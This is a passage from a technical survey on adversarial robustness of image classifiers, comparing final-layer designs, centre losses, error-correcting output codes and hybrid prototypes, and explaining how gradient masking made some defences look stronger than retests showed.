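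| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 49.66 / 0.00 | 41.59 / 11.63 |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | The same classes | 80.20 / 0.00 | 64.96 / 25.16 |
| Half of CIFAR-100's classes | The other classes | 71.44 / 0.00 | 58.48 / 15.86 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.49 / 0.01 | 88.33 / 22.66 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 72.84 / 0.05 | 68.88 / 15.21 |

In each row the final layer is the same kind and is trained the same way, so the difference in robustness must come from the extractor. The attack is fairly weak. A stronger one could hardly change the result for ordinary features, but it could shrink the advantage of robust features.

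Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, found that robust features do not guarantee a robust classifier. They froze adversarially trained feature extractors and retrained the final linear layer from scratch on unaltered images. This could noticeably improve accuracy on such images, but it reduced robustness by even more. They conclude that a robust network's features still contain fragile information, which the original final layer had learned not to use.

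The margin formula shows how this loss can happen, because a new final layer can use directions in which the same extractor has a higher gain. Training on unaltered images does not penalize those directions. It is unclear why Shafahi and colleagues saw no such loss on CIFAR-10, but the two groups used different networks and trained them with different perturbation norms. Whether a classifier keeps the robustness of its features therefore depends on its final layer.

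Schlarmann and colleagues made the opposite change to CLIP in *Robust CLIP* (2024). They fine-tuned only the extractor, which is the image encoder, and kept the classifier, whose class vectors come from text descriptions. The training needs no labels and pushes an attacked image's features toward those the original encoder gave the unaltered image. The resulting model is much more robust than the original CLIP, which again suggests that the vulnerability comes from the extractor.

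### Can a better final layer rescue ordinary features?

The table's columns for ordinary features only partly test this, because the new layers were trained without attacked images. A full test would freeze an ordinary extractor and train only the final layer adversarially. That training could favor directions with low gain, as in the earlier example of two features that rise and fall together.

The feature-copying results suggest that it would not find much. If an attacker can bring nearly the whole feature vector close to that of another image, the projections onto most directions will be close too. A few low-gain directions might still separate the classes, since the match has an average error of 12%. But those directions would also have to carry enough information to classify ordinary images, and the distances that Sabour and colleagues measured do not show whether they do.

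### The feature-compression theory

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue instead that features are fragile because a network bases its decision on a small part of the information that distinguishes the classes. An attacker then needs to change only that part, but would have to change much more to fool a classifier that used all the information.

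Their first theorem is about d images, each made of d random numbers from a standard normal distribution and each in its own class. Any two images are about √(2d) apart, so a rule that picks the nearest image tolerates changes of about √(2d)/2. For d = 3,072, the number of inputs in a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 39. Suppose a network gives each image a logit of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class. The theorem states that, with high probability, a change no larger than a constant that does not depend on d is enough to fool the network.

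The proof treats the network as linear. The weight vector for one class must then be perpendicular to the images of all d − 1 other classes, which leaves only one direction. An image has a length of about √d, but the part of it along that direction is typically about 1. An attacker can remove this small part and add a similarly small one that produces the logit of another class. Under the distributions in the proof, the whole change is typically about 2 long, compared with 39 for the nearest-image rule.

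The result depends heavily on requiring exact zeros. Suppose instead that the logit for class i is x_i·x/d, where x_i is the image of that class. Each image's own logit is then about 1, and its other logits typically differ from 0 by only about 0.02 when d = 3,072. This classifier is also linear and gets every image right, but fooling it takes a change of about √(d/2), or 39, as it does for the nearest-image rule. The fragility in the theorem therefore comes from fitting the targets perfectly, and a classifier with a linear layer or a softmax can avoid it. Gao and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that it agrees with their measurements of trained networks, and they extend the analysis to nonlinear networks and larger datasets.

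The theory also conflicts with part of the account by Ilyas and colleagues. If a non-robust pattern is one piece of a larger robust pattern, a robust classifier may need it, and removing it from the training images would be a mistake. The results from the robust training set are evidence against the theory, because removing such patterns made networks more robust. But those networks were still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, which we would also expect if the procedure had removed something useful.

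Other results are compatible with compression but don't confirm it. In the fixed version of the mislabelling experiment, networks relied on faint patterns even though the visible content predicted the training labels just as consistently, which fits a network that uses only part of the available information. Carletti and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks have more feature maps (the grids of activations inside convolutional layers) that are active for every image, and more that nearly duplicate one another. Duplicates could spread a decision over many units and make it harder to disturb, which would fit the theory. But they also reduce the number of distinct signals, so robust networks may in this sense compress more. None of these experiments varied how much information a network used while holding everything else fixed, so the theory is plausible but has not been decisively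 tested.

### What freezing one part leaves out

These experiments freeze the extractor, so they are evidence against repairing an ordinary network by replacing its last layer after training. They don't test whether a new classifier or loss can produce robust features when the whole network trains with it from the start. In normal training, the extractor and the final layer learn together, so a different classifier or loss could still lower the extractor's gain.

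## New classifiers and losses without adversarial training

Several groups have trained whole networks with a new classifier or loss, using only unaltered images, and their own tests usually showed large gains in robustness. Outside researchers retested two of these defences with better-designed attacks and found that the gains almost disappeared. The groups behind most of the other defences reported tests against only weak attacks.

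### Fixed class centres

*Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* proposed leaving the final layer untrained. Before training, an algorithm places the class centres in a simplex arrangement, and the feature extractor then learns to fit them. The network scores class i by −½‖z − μ_i‖², where μ_i is the centre of the class, and trains with ordinary cross-entropy. Because the centres all have the same length, this is equivalent to a softmax classifier with the centres as weight vectors and zero biases.

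The theoretical case for the design concerns only feature margins. Suppose the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in every direction, and two centres lie a distance Δ apart. The average distance from a feature vector to the boundary between them is then

√(2/π) exp(−Δ²/8) + (Δ/2)(1 − 2Φ(−Δ/2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For well-separated centres this is almost exactly Δ/2. Cross-validation favoured centres of length 10, which for ten classes are 14.9 apart, so the average feature margin should be about 7.5.

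The table gives the reported accuracy, in per cent, of two ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10. The L∞ budgets are 0.04 and 0.20 on a scale where pixel values span a range of 1, or about 10/255 and 51/255.

| Attack | Ordinary, 0.04 | Fixed centres, 0.04 | Ordinary, 0.20 | Fixed centres, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, untargeted | 20.0 | 91.3 | 10.7 | 89.5 |
| Several steps, untargeted | 5.5 | 91.2 | 4.2 | 89.7 |
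| Several steps, targeted | 0.2 | 70.0 | 0.6 | 31.2 |

The network with fixed centres was 92.0% accurate on unaltered images, so the untargeted attacks hardly affected it, even at a budget where the perturbation is clearly visible. The last row shows that those attacks were missing adversarial examples that exist. At the larger budget, the targeted attack fooled the network on more than two thirds of the images and the untargeted one on about a tenth, even though every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one.

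Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, fooled both networks nearly 100% of the time. On a 0–255 pixel scale, the network with fixed centres required an average distortion of 2.80, which is about four times the 0.67 required for the ordinary network but still small. A year later, Pang and colleagues tested the fixed-centre method against 50 steps of PGD at the smaller budget of 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 9.7% under the untargeted attack and to 1% or less under the targeted one.

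### The centre loss

Pang and colleagues made that test while introducing a successor. They kept the fixed centres but removed the softmax from training, and used half the squared distance from the features to the centre of the correct class as the loss:

L = ½‖z − μ_y‖²

A trained network assigns an image to the nearest centre, which is again equivalent to a linear rule. Unlike cross-entropy, the loss has its only minimum at the centre itself. Because the centres are fixed, the loss has no trivial solution in which all features and centres shrink to zero. An earlier centre loss from face recognition learned its centres along with the features, so it had to be combined with cross-entropy to rule out that solution.

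Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed that robust learning can require many more training examples than ordinary learning. Pang and colleagues could not add images, so they tried to use a new loss to pack the existing ones more densely in feature space. They define density as the number of training points in a small region divided by the region's volume. They argue that cross-entropy lets features spread out because it constrains only the differences between logits. It also divides the data into small groups, because the loss near a feature vector depends mainly on the correct class and its closest rival, and ImageNet's 1.3 million training images give fewer than two per pair of classes on average. Under the centre loss, all the images of a class gather around one point, and the density there grows without limit as the loss approaches zero.

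The weak step in the argument is inferring robustness from density. Packing features together gives the network no new information about how an image may change. A feature extractor can map every training image to its class centre and still be very sensitive to changes in inputs that lie between those images. Neural collapse produces this arrangement, and the collapsed networks that Su and colleagues attacked had no robust accuracy.

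Pang and colleagues tested the loss with attacks they had adapted to it. Their CIFAR-10 results for 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 are below, in per cent.

| Training | Unaltered | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9 | ≤ 1 | 3.6 |
| Cross-entropy with learned centres | 92.8 | ≤ 1 | 4.3 |
| Fixed centres, 2018 version | 92.4 | ≤ 1 | 9.7 |
| Centre loss, random centres | 92.3 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
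| Centre loss, simplex centres | 92.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 |

The version with random centres, a useful control, gave most of the apparent improvement, so the pull towards a centre mattered more than the simplex arrangement. Pang and colleagues also ran a black-box attack that estimates gradients from many queries. As they raised the number of queries per step, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36.0% they had measured with ten steps of white-box PGD. They took the agreement as evidence against gradient masking. But both attacks maximised the same loss. If increasing that loss doesn't reliably move inputs towards the decision boundary, both attacks can give similar accuracies that are too high.

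### How a saturated softmax hides the boundary

Tramèr and colleagues chose to retest the centre loss as a representative of defences that replace cross-entropy, and expected it to be strong because it improved on an earlier method. They found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. These values follow from the design, in which a feature vector at its own centre has a squared distance of 0 to that centre and 14.9², or about 222, to each of the others.

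A network with one pixel and two classes shows how such logits affect an attack. Raising the pixel by t makes the gap, the correct logit minus the wrong one, equal to 2 − 80t. The gap closes at t = 0.025, within the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−gap)), and its slope at the original image is 80 times the probability of the wrong class. We then multiply both logits by 10 or by 100.

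| Logits multiplied by | Gap | Probability of wrong class | Slope of loss | Change that fools the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.12 | 9.5 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.025 |
| 100 | 200 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸³ | 0.025 |

The last column never changes, because two equal logits stay equal when both are multiplied by the same number. The slope shrinks sharply. In the second row it is tiny but still usable, since PGD under an L∞ budget needs only its sign. In the third row it is far below 10⁻⁴⁵, roughly the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so the computer stores it as zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the input unchanged.

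Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) prove in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* that once the largest probability has rounded to 1, raising its logit further doesn't change the output. They made adversarial images that a ResNet-50 classified as "radio", all with a confidence of 1 but with logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest logit for any real image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52.

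A targeted attack avoids this problem because it tries to lower −log p_i for a chosen wrong class i. In the example, this loss is log(1 + exp(gap)), which is close to the gap itself when the gap is large. Its slope in the third row has magnitude 8,000, provided the software computes the logarithm directly from the logits. Saturation therefore probably explains the odd pattern in the 2018 results. In that network, a feature vector at its centre has a logit gap of 111, large enough for the wrong classes' probabilities to round to zero, which stops an untargeted attack but not a targeted one.

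### The retest of the centre loss

Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant, a known remedy for saturation, and accuracy fell from 24% to 18%. This worried them, because a change of scale should not help an attack that is already working. They then stopped using the softmax and, for each wrong class i, minimised the squared distance from the features to that class's centre, ‖z − μ_i‖². Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

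The gradient of this loss with respect to the features is 2(z − μ_i). At the start of the attack, when z is close to its own centre and cross-entropy provides no useful gradient, this gradient has a length of about 30. It points directly away from the target, so stepping against it moves z toward the target.

Tramèr and colleagues write that the defence came without an analysis of adaptive attacks. This is not quite fair, since Pang and colleagues had used losses based on distance, including the same targeted one. Two differences could explain why their attacks found so much less:

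- Their untargeted PGD attack pushed the features away from the correct centre. The gradient of that loss is close to zero when the features start at the centre. The attack can also succeed on its own terms by moving the features in a direction that the classifier ignores, which adds the same amount to every squared distance and leaves the prediction alone.
- Their targeted attack aimed at one class at a time, whereas Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class and needed only one success. If attempts on different classes succeeded independently, four of them would reduce 26.6% to 0.5%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how much the extra targets can matter.

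In the retest, features that started at their centre had to move at least 7.5 units to reach a boundary, while an L∞ change of 0.031 to a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of at most 1.72. The features therefore moved more than four times as far as the pixels. The centre loss had produced the large feature margin it was designed for, but the extractor amplified the pixel changes enough to cancel it.

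The loss did have one benefit that masking can't explain, which was better accuracy under random noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, Pang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 69.3%, compared with 52.0% for softmax training. Resistance to noise is useful, but much easier to achieve than resistance to an attacker.

### Error-correcting output codes

Another group of defences assigns each class a codeword, which is a string of bits, and gives the network one output per bit instead of one per class. Suppose cats have the codeword 000000, dogs 111100 and lorries 001111. The first output then has to separate dogs from cats and lorries, and the third has to separate cats from dogs and lorries. If a dog image produces 101100, one bit is wrong, but the string is still closer to the dog codeword (one difference) than to either of the others (three differences each).

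If every pair of codewords differs in at least θ places, the code can correct up to (θ − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down. In the example, θ is 4, so the code corrects one error. With one output per class, the codewords for three classes are 100, 010 and 001, which differ in only two places, so no errors can be corrected. The hope is that an error-correcting code will force an attacker to change many outputs at once, and that outputs trained on different tasks will not fail together.

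Verma and Swami (2019) built such a network for CIFAR-10 and reported an accuracy of 57.4% at ε = 0.031. They also reported nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which no classifier can achieve. With pixels between 0 and 1, a perturbation of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a classifier would get only one image in ten right. Verma and Swami took the steep fall in accuracy as ε grew as evidence that their gradients were sound, but Tramèr and colleagues took its failure to reach zero as proof that the gradients were not.

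The defence's code squeezed each output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the cross-entropy attack then took another logarithm. Rounding errors across these steps ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing step and the first logarithm, attacked with a logit-difference loss, and brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, repeated every attack from five random starts, and counted an attack as successful if the network misclassified the image at any step. This brought accuracy below 5%.

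### Codes with separate networks

Verma and Swami's outputs were not very independent, because each group of four outputs shared most of its layers. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) tested whether this sharing was to blame. They trained networks with codewords of 16, 32 and 64 bits, in which four outputs shared a feature extractor, two shared one, or each output had its own. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images under the most successful of eight L∞ attacks at 0.031.

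| Codeword length | Four outputs share | Two outputs share | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4 | 7.1 | 26.4 |
| 32 bits | 3.3 | 11.7 | 25.0 |
| 64 bits | 5.6 | 12.0 | 23.6 |

Within each row, the codewords have the same length and are read by the same rule. The rule multiplies the outputs by each codeword, written as +1s and −1s, and picks the largest sum, so it is a final linear layer with fixed weights. In all three codes, every pair of codewords differs in at least half its places, so the angle between any two weight vectors is at least 90 degrees. The classifier therefore has well-separated weight vectors in all nine networks, and robustness depends mostly on whether the outputs have their own extractors.

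The number of networks alone does not explain the result, because an ensemble of 16 ordinary networks with summed probabilities had almost zero accuracy under the strongest attack. Giving the networks different tasks also seems necessary. Codes with 64-bit codewords can correct 15 wrong bits, compared with 3 for 16-bit codewords, but they were no more robust when the networks shared nothing. Philippon and Gagné suspect that a longer code contains more outputs with similar tasks, which the same perturbation can fool.

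Their count of wrong bits supports this account. When outputs shared extractors, attacks most often flipped the same number of bits as separates the two closest codewords, as one would expect if the attack moved the output all the way to another class. Su and colleagues saw similar movement between clusters in ordinary networks. With separate 16-bit extractors, the number of flipped bits varied more and was often only just large enough to change the answer.

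The 26.4% accuracy is the best result in this group of defences, but stronger attacks may lower it. Plain PGD left accuracy at 41.1%. Counting an attack as successful if any image along the way fooled the classifier, rather than only the final one, reduced this to 26.4%, so the attack often found adversarial examples and then lost them. All the attacks were untargeted, and aiming at every wrong class was one of the steps that had taken Verma and Swami's network from under 20% to under 5%. The result is more credible because accuracy fell to about zero at a budget of 0.08, which rules out the crudest kind of masking. The defence needs 16 full networks, and its accuracy on unaltered images is 85.8%, against 90.9% for the ordinary ensemble.

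### The Gauss network

Hess and colleagues start from a trained softmax network, use the mean feature vector of each class as its centroid, and continue training to bring the features closer to these centroids. The confidence in class k is exp(−‖z − C_k‖²), where z is the image's feature vector and C_k is the class's centroid. Unlike softmax probabilities, these confidences need not add up to 1, so an image far from every centroid can have a confidence near zero in all classes. With ten classes, the network treats an image as an outlier if its highest confidence is below 0.1.

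They tested this on 500 CIFAR-10 images with the one-pixel attack, which can change a single pixel by any amount. The attack fooled the ordinary networks on 33 to 52% of the images and the Gauss networks on 5 to 18%. Across six pairs of networks, the success rate fell by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8, while accuracy on unaltered images differed by at most 0.3 percentage points within each pair.

This is weak evidence of robustness in general. A one-pixel attack can exploit only a tiny part of the sensitivity that the linear account describes. It is also a mild test, since it failed on at least 48% of the images even against ordinary networks with no defence, while PGD at 8/255 succeeds on almost all images. Some of the reduction may also come from the outlier rule, in which case the fair comparison would be with a softmax network that can also reject images. The only other attack tested was the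 one-step gradient method, on MNIST.

The tests include no iterative or adaptive attack. Like the centre loss, the Gauss network pulls features towards fixed points and measures distance to them, so a natural adaptive attack could minimise the distance to a wrong class's centroid. Optimising the confidence score directly would work poorly, because exp(−‖z − C_k‖²) rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic once the squared distance exceeds about 103.

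### Large margins that take account of gain

The losses above enlarge feature margins and leave the gain to chance. Elsayed and colleagues put both into the loss. For a correct class y and a wrong class i, they penalise

max(0, γ + (s_i − s_y) / ‖∇s_i − ∇s_y‖)

The fraction is the estimated distance to the boundary and is negative when the classification is correct, so the penalty is zero once a correctly classified example is farther from the boundary than the target γ. The gradients ∇ are taken with respect to the pixels or the activations of a hidden layer. The full loss adds the penalties from several layers to a small amount of cross-entropy.

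This loss is in principle the best motivated of the group, but a training shortcut weakens it. Differentiating the denominator takes a lot of computation, so Elsayed and colleagues recalculated it for each batch but treated it as a constant when updating the weights. Each update therefore widens the logit gap but never directly lowers the gain. The gain only determines which images still count as too close to the boundary and how strongly each one influences the update. On MNIST, they found that the shortcut made little difference to accuracy, but this doesn't show how it affects robustness on harder images.

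They tested the networks with the one-step gradient method and its iterative version, using both white-box attacks and adversarial images made for an ordinary network. The improvement of about 14 points on CIFAR-10 came from the second test, which is easier. On ImageNet, accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 0.1 rose from 33% for the undefended network to 44%. This attack is a poor test of a defense, because it left the undefended network 33% accurate even at such a large budget. Networks with penalties at all layers also withstood attacks better than those with a penalty only at the input, which is surprising because the method is meant to enlarge the input margin. These results justify another trial with stronger attacks and with the denominator included in the updates.

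### Training each layer for compactness

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, blame end-to-end training for leaving the hidden layers fragile. They train one layer at a time, freeze it and move on to the next. Each layer has its own loss:

|d_F/d_B − α| + β × cross-entropy

Here d_F measures the squared distances between the features of images from different classes, d_B measures them for images from the same class, and α is the ratio the layer should reach. The cross-entropy comes from a temporary classifier on top of the layer, whose random weights stay fixed. The final classifier is trained after all the hidden layers.

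The method promotes compact classes, but much less so than the centre loss. The target ratio is only slightly above 1, for example 1.1, so images of different classes need to be only slightly further apart on average than images of the same class. If each class collapsed to a single point, the ratio would be infinite. Tight clusters are therefore unlikely to explain any robustness the method produces. Ren and colleagues point instead to the variance of the features, which in their networks falls off quickly after the first few directions. They associate this with a smooth response to small changes in the input.

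The main experiments used fully connected networks with three hidden layers, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28 × 28 grey pixels. Accuracy declined more slowly than in a conventionally trained network under both the one-step gradient method and Gaussian noise. Deeper layers were more robust than earlier ones. Neither test can detect gradient masking, which is a particular concern here because the hidden units use the tanh function. Tanh is almost flat for large inputs, so a network could resist a one-step attack because its units have saturated. Running PGD with many steps and a logit-difference loss would check for this and take little compute.

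### Does a broken defence refute its idea?

One network's failure proves little about the principle behind it, and Tramèr and colleagues agree. They say that they do not regard the techniques as worthless and that some version of them may improve robustness, but that anyone who claims it does must support the claim with a strong adaptive evaluation.

How much a retest refutes depends on why the defence failed. The failure of Verma and Swami's network did not rule out the idea of codes, because the network's outputs shared layers and so did not meet the condition the idea depends on. Philippon and Gagné met that condition and found some robustness. The failure of the centre loss is harder to explain away, because its centres were optimally spread and its features gathered around them as intended, yet the network had almost no robust accuracy. Together with the attacks on collapsed networks,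 this refutes the claim that compact, well-separated features are enough for robustness. Such features may still help when something else keeps the gain low.

### What a convincing trial would need

The tester should take the most care in choosing the attack's loss, since a poor choice made the tests of both the centre loss and the output codes misleading. The loss should follow the rule the network uses to classify, and a higher value should always mean that the image is closer to a wrong answer. For a nearest-centre rule, the loss should compare the distance to the correct centre with the distance to each wrong one. The tester should target every wrong class from several random starts and count an image as robust only if all the attempts fail. For comparison, the tester should run equally strong attacks on an ordinary softmax network with the same architecture, which should also be able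 to reject images if the defence can.

The trial should also include the quick checks for gradient masking. The results reported for the 2018 network failed one of these checks because a targeted attack was more effective than an untargeted one. Those for Verma and Swami's codes failed another at a perturbation budget of 0.5. Both failures were present before anyone had designed a new attack.

Attacks that don't use a defence's gradients are a further check on whether it works. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, describe an attacker who queries the defended network for labels, trains a substitute network on them, and attacks the substitute with ordinary white-box methods. Saturation in the defended network cannot interfere with the substitute's gradients. They tested nine recent defences with this and other black-box attacks, and seven of the defences improved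 on an undefended network by less than 25%.

Even if a defence passes all these tests, we may not know why it works. Pang and colleagues' comparison of random and simplex centres is a good model for finding out, because it changes the arrangement and keeps the loss the same. A trial could also measure each network's feature margin and gain on the same images. If robust accuracy rose while the gain stayed the same, the arrangement of the features would explain the improvement. If the gain fell, the new loss would have worked by training a less sensitive extractor, and researchers could then test whether a penalty on the gain would achieve the same thing more directly.

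## New classifiers combined with adversarial training

Adversarial training lowers the feature extractor's gain, which most of the new classifiers and losses left uncontrolled. Once the gain is low, a better final layer may help more. Carletti and colleagues had already found that a poorly chosen final layer wastes some of the robustness in its features, so a well-chosen one might recover some that adversarial training leaves unused. Several groups report improvements of a few percentage points from changing the final layer, but improvements of that size are hard to distinguish from the effects of a weak attack, extra training or more data.

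### The results to beat

In April 2026, the highest confirmed robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, achieved by a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%. Bunzel gives a higher robust accuracy of 75.28%, but that figure is for the same network with MeanSparse, an operator that Amini and colleagues add after training to suppress small variations in the network's features. Under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, accuracy falls to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it.

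The best AutoAttack result after that is from a paper outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Wu, Song and colleagues trained a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. It reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) lists a Swin-L transformer by Xu and colleagues as the top-ranked model on the leaderboard for ImageNet at 4/255. Wang measured its robust accuracy at 58.3% on 5,000 images, and its accuracy without an attack at 78.5%.

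Robust models lose even more accuracy on unaltered images when the dataset has more classes than CIFAR-10. In Bunzel's comparison of similar architectures, the average loss was 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points when only identical architectures are compared. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, though the gap is partly due to differences in architecture. Any further loss of accuracy from a new classifier therefore needs to be justified.

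### Hypersphere embedding

In 2020, Pang and other colleagues followed the centre loss with hypersphere embedding, which they combined with adversarial training. It divides the feature vector and each row of weights by its own length and leaves out the biases. The logit of class i is then s cos θ_i, where θ_i is the angle between the features and the weight vector of the class, and s is a fixed scale. During training, the loss also subtracts a margin m from the cosine of the correct class:

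L = −log [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ_{i≠y} exp(s cos θ_i) ) ]

To reach a given loss, the network has to turn the features further towards the correct weight vector than it would without the margin.

In the earlier example, the features are (3, 1) and the weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosines are 0.95 and 0.32. With a scale of s = 10, the logit gap is 6.3. It is also 6.3 for features (15, 5), so lengthening the features no longer lowers the loss. A margin of m = 0.2 reduces the gap in the training loss to 4.3, so training keeps pushing the features toward the direction of the correct weight vector. Because the weight vectors have equal length, choosing the class with the largest cosine is the same as choosing the nearest centroid, with the weight vectors as centroids.

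Normalisation alone does not control the input margin. A small change in the features z turns their direction by the part of the change perpendicular to z, divided by the length of z, so the same perpendicular change turns a short feature vector more than a long one. For example, (3, 1) and (0.3, 0.1) have the same cosines, but the second reaches the boundary after moving a tenth as far. If the Jacobian is the same for both, the second also has a tenth of the input margin. The normalised loss on unaltered images does not prevent this, so adversarial training has to.

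On RobustBench, the hypersphere network has a robust accuracy of 53.74%, with 85.14% on unaltered images. It is a WideResNet-34-20 trained without extra data. Other networks with the same architecture and no extra data provide a rough comparison:

| Leaderboard entry | Unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* | 85.34 | 53.42 |
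| *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* | 85.14 | 53.74 |
| *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* | 86.43 | 54.39 |
| *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* | 85.64 | 56.82 |
| *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* | 86.10 | 58.09 |

The entries differ in many training details, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation. It does show that methods that keep an ordinary classifier and change other parts of training have done at least as well.

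The leaderboard also includes a network trained with Pang and colleagues' earlier centre loss. Without adversarial training, that loss left less than 0.5% accuracy in Tramèr and colleagues' retest. The leaderboard's version, a small ResNet-32, has 43.48%, so almost all of its robustness must come from adversarial training. Another entry uses metric learning, with a loss that pulls images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. It has 47.41%, which is 3.4 points more than Mądry and colleagues' network with the same architecture, but again the two differ in more than the loss.

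### Are inner products more sensitive than distances?

Wang argues that part of the vulnerability comes from the inner products in an ordinary final layer, and that Euclidean distances are less sensitive. To support this, Wang compares the relative change in one logit when an attack moves the features z by a vector e.

For a linear layer without biases, the logit is w·z. If θ is the angle between z and w, and γ the angle between e and w, the relative change is

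‖e‖ |cos γ| / (‖z‖ |cos θ|)

For a distance to a centroid c, the relative change is at most ‖e‖/‖z − c‖, because moving a point by ‖e‖ cannot change its distance to another point by more than that. If φ is the angle between z and c, the distance is also at least ‖z‖ sin φ. The inner product must therefore be at least as sensitive as the distance whenever

|cos θ| / sin φ ≤ |cos γ|

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For such vectors, cos θ is close to 0 and sin φ is close to 1, so the condition almost always holds. Real features are not random, so Wang measured the angles in two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. With an ordinary final layer, the features made an average angle of 66.8 degrees with the weight vector of the correct class and 90.0 degrees with the others. In the network trained with distances, the averages were 74.3 and 101.3 degrees.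 These averages make the left side of the condition about 0.41 for the correct class and close to zero for a typical wrong class.

Although the algebra is sound, relative change in a logit is the wrong measure of robustness because a prediction depends on the differences between logits. If a wrong class's logit doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 while the correct logit stays at 10, the gap between them shrinks only from 9.99 to 9.98, and the prediction is almost as safe as before. Near-perpendicular weight vectors produce many such tiny logits, which is why the linear layer looks so sensitive by this measure.

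The running example shows that two classifiers can differ in this measure and still make the same decision on every input. The linear layer with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the same predictions as a nearest-centroid rule with centroids (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Suppose an attack moves the features from (3, 1) to (2.5, 1.5):

| | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 3 | 2.5 | −17% |
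| Logit of class 2 | 1 | 1.5 | +50% |
| Distance to centroid 1 | 2.69 | 2.50 | −7% |
| Distance to centroid 2 | 3.04 | 2.69 | −11% |

The logits change by a larger percentage than the distances, but both rules switch class at the same point, (2, 2). Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers single logits and leaves open the effect on the predicted class.

Wang also reports an experiment with ordinary training. A ResNet-34 with a linear layer lost nearly all its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under small perturbations found by AutoAttack's version of PGD, while one with a distance classifier stayed accurate. Since the two decision rules can draw the same boundaries, either the second network's features were more robust or the attack was worse at finding adversarial examples for it. The retest of the centre loss makes the second explanation a serious possibility.

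### Hybrid prototypes

Wang also says that plain distance classifiers do badly when there are many classes, and proposes a system that combines both kinds of classifier. It classifies a whole batch of images at once:

1. The feature extractor computes the features, and the existing linear layer predicts a class for each image.
2. The system averages the features of all the images in the batch that the linear layer assigned to the same class. These averages are the batch prototypes.
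3. It combines them with dataset prototypes, which are running averages of each class's features that it collected during training with the correct labels.
4. A learned linear map, the mixer, turns each pair of prototypes into one hybrid prototype.
5. The system assigns each image to the class with the nearest hybrid prototype.

The hard choice of class in step 2 has no useful gradient, so during training Wang uses it to compute predictions but replaces it with the softmax probabilities to compute gradients.

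Wang took published, adversarially trained networks, froze their parameters and adversarially trained the new module for one epoch on CIFAR-10 and two on the other datasets. The CIFAR networks are by Cui, Zekai Wang, Jia, Bartoldson and their colleagues, and the ImageNet networks are by Xu, Amini, Singh, Mo and their colleagues. The table gives percentage accuracy with the original linear layer and with hybrid prototypes.

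| Base network | Dataset | Unaltered, linear | Unaltered, hybrid | Robust, linear | Robust, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui | CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 91.8 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Zekai Wang | CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 92.0 | 71.3 | 72.9 |
| Jia | CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 82.8 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| Bartoldson | CIFAR-10 | 93.7 | 91.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Cui | CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 72.9 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Zekai Wang | CIFAR-100 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 42.7 | 43.1 |
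| Jia | CIFAR-100 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| Xu | ImageNet | 78.5 | 78.0 | 58.3 | 60.6 |
| Amini | ImageNet | 77.8 | 76.1 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| Singh | ImageNet | 72.8 | 68.4 | 48.1 | 49.6 |
| Mo | ImageNet | 68.0 | 67.7 | 33.0 | 35.7 |

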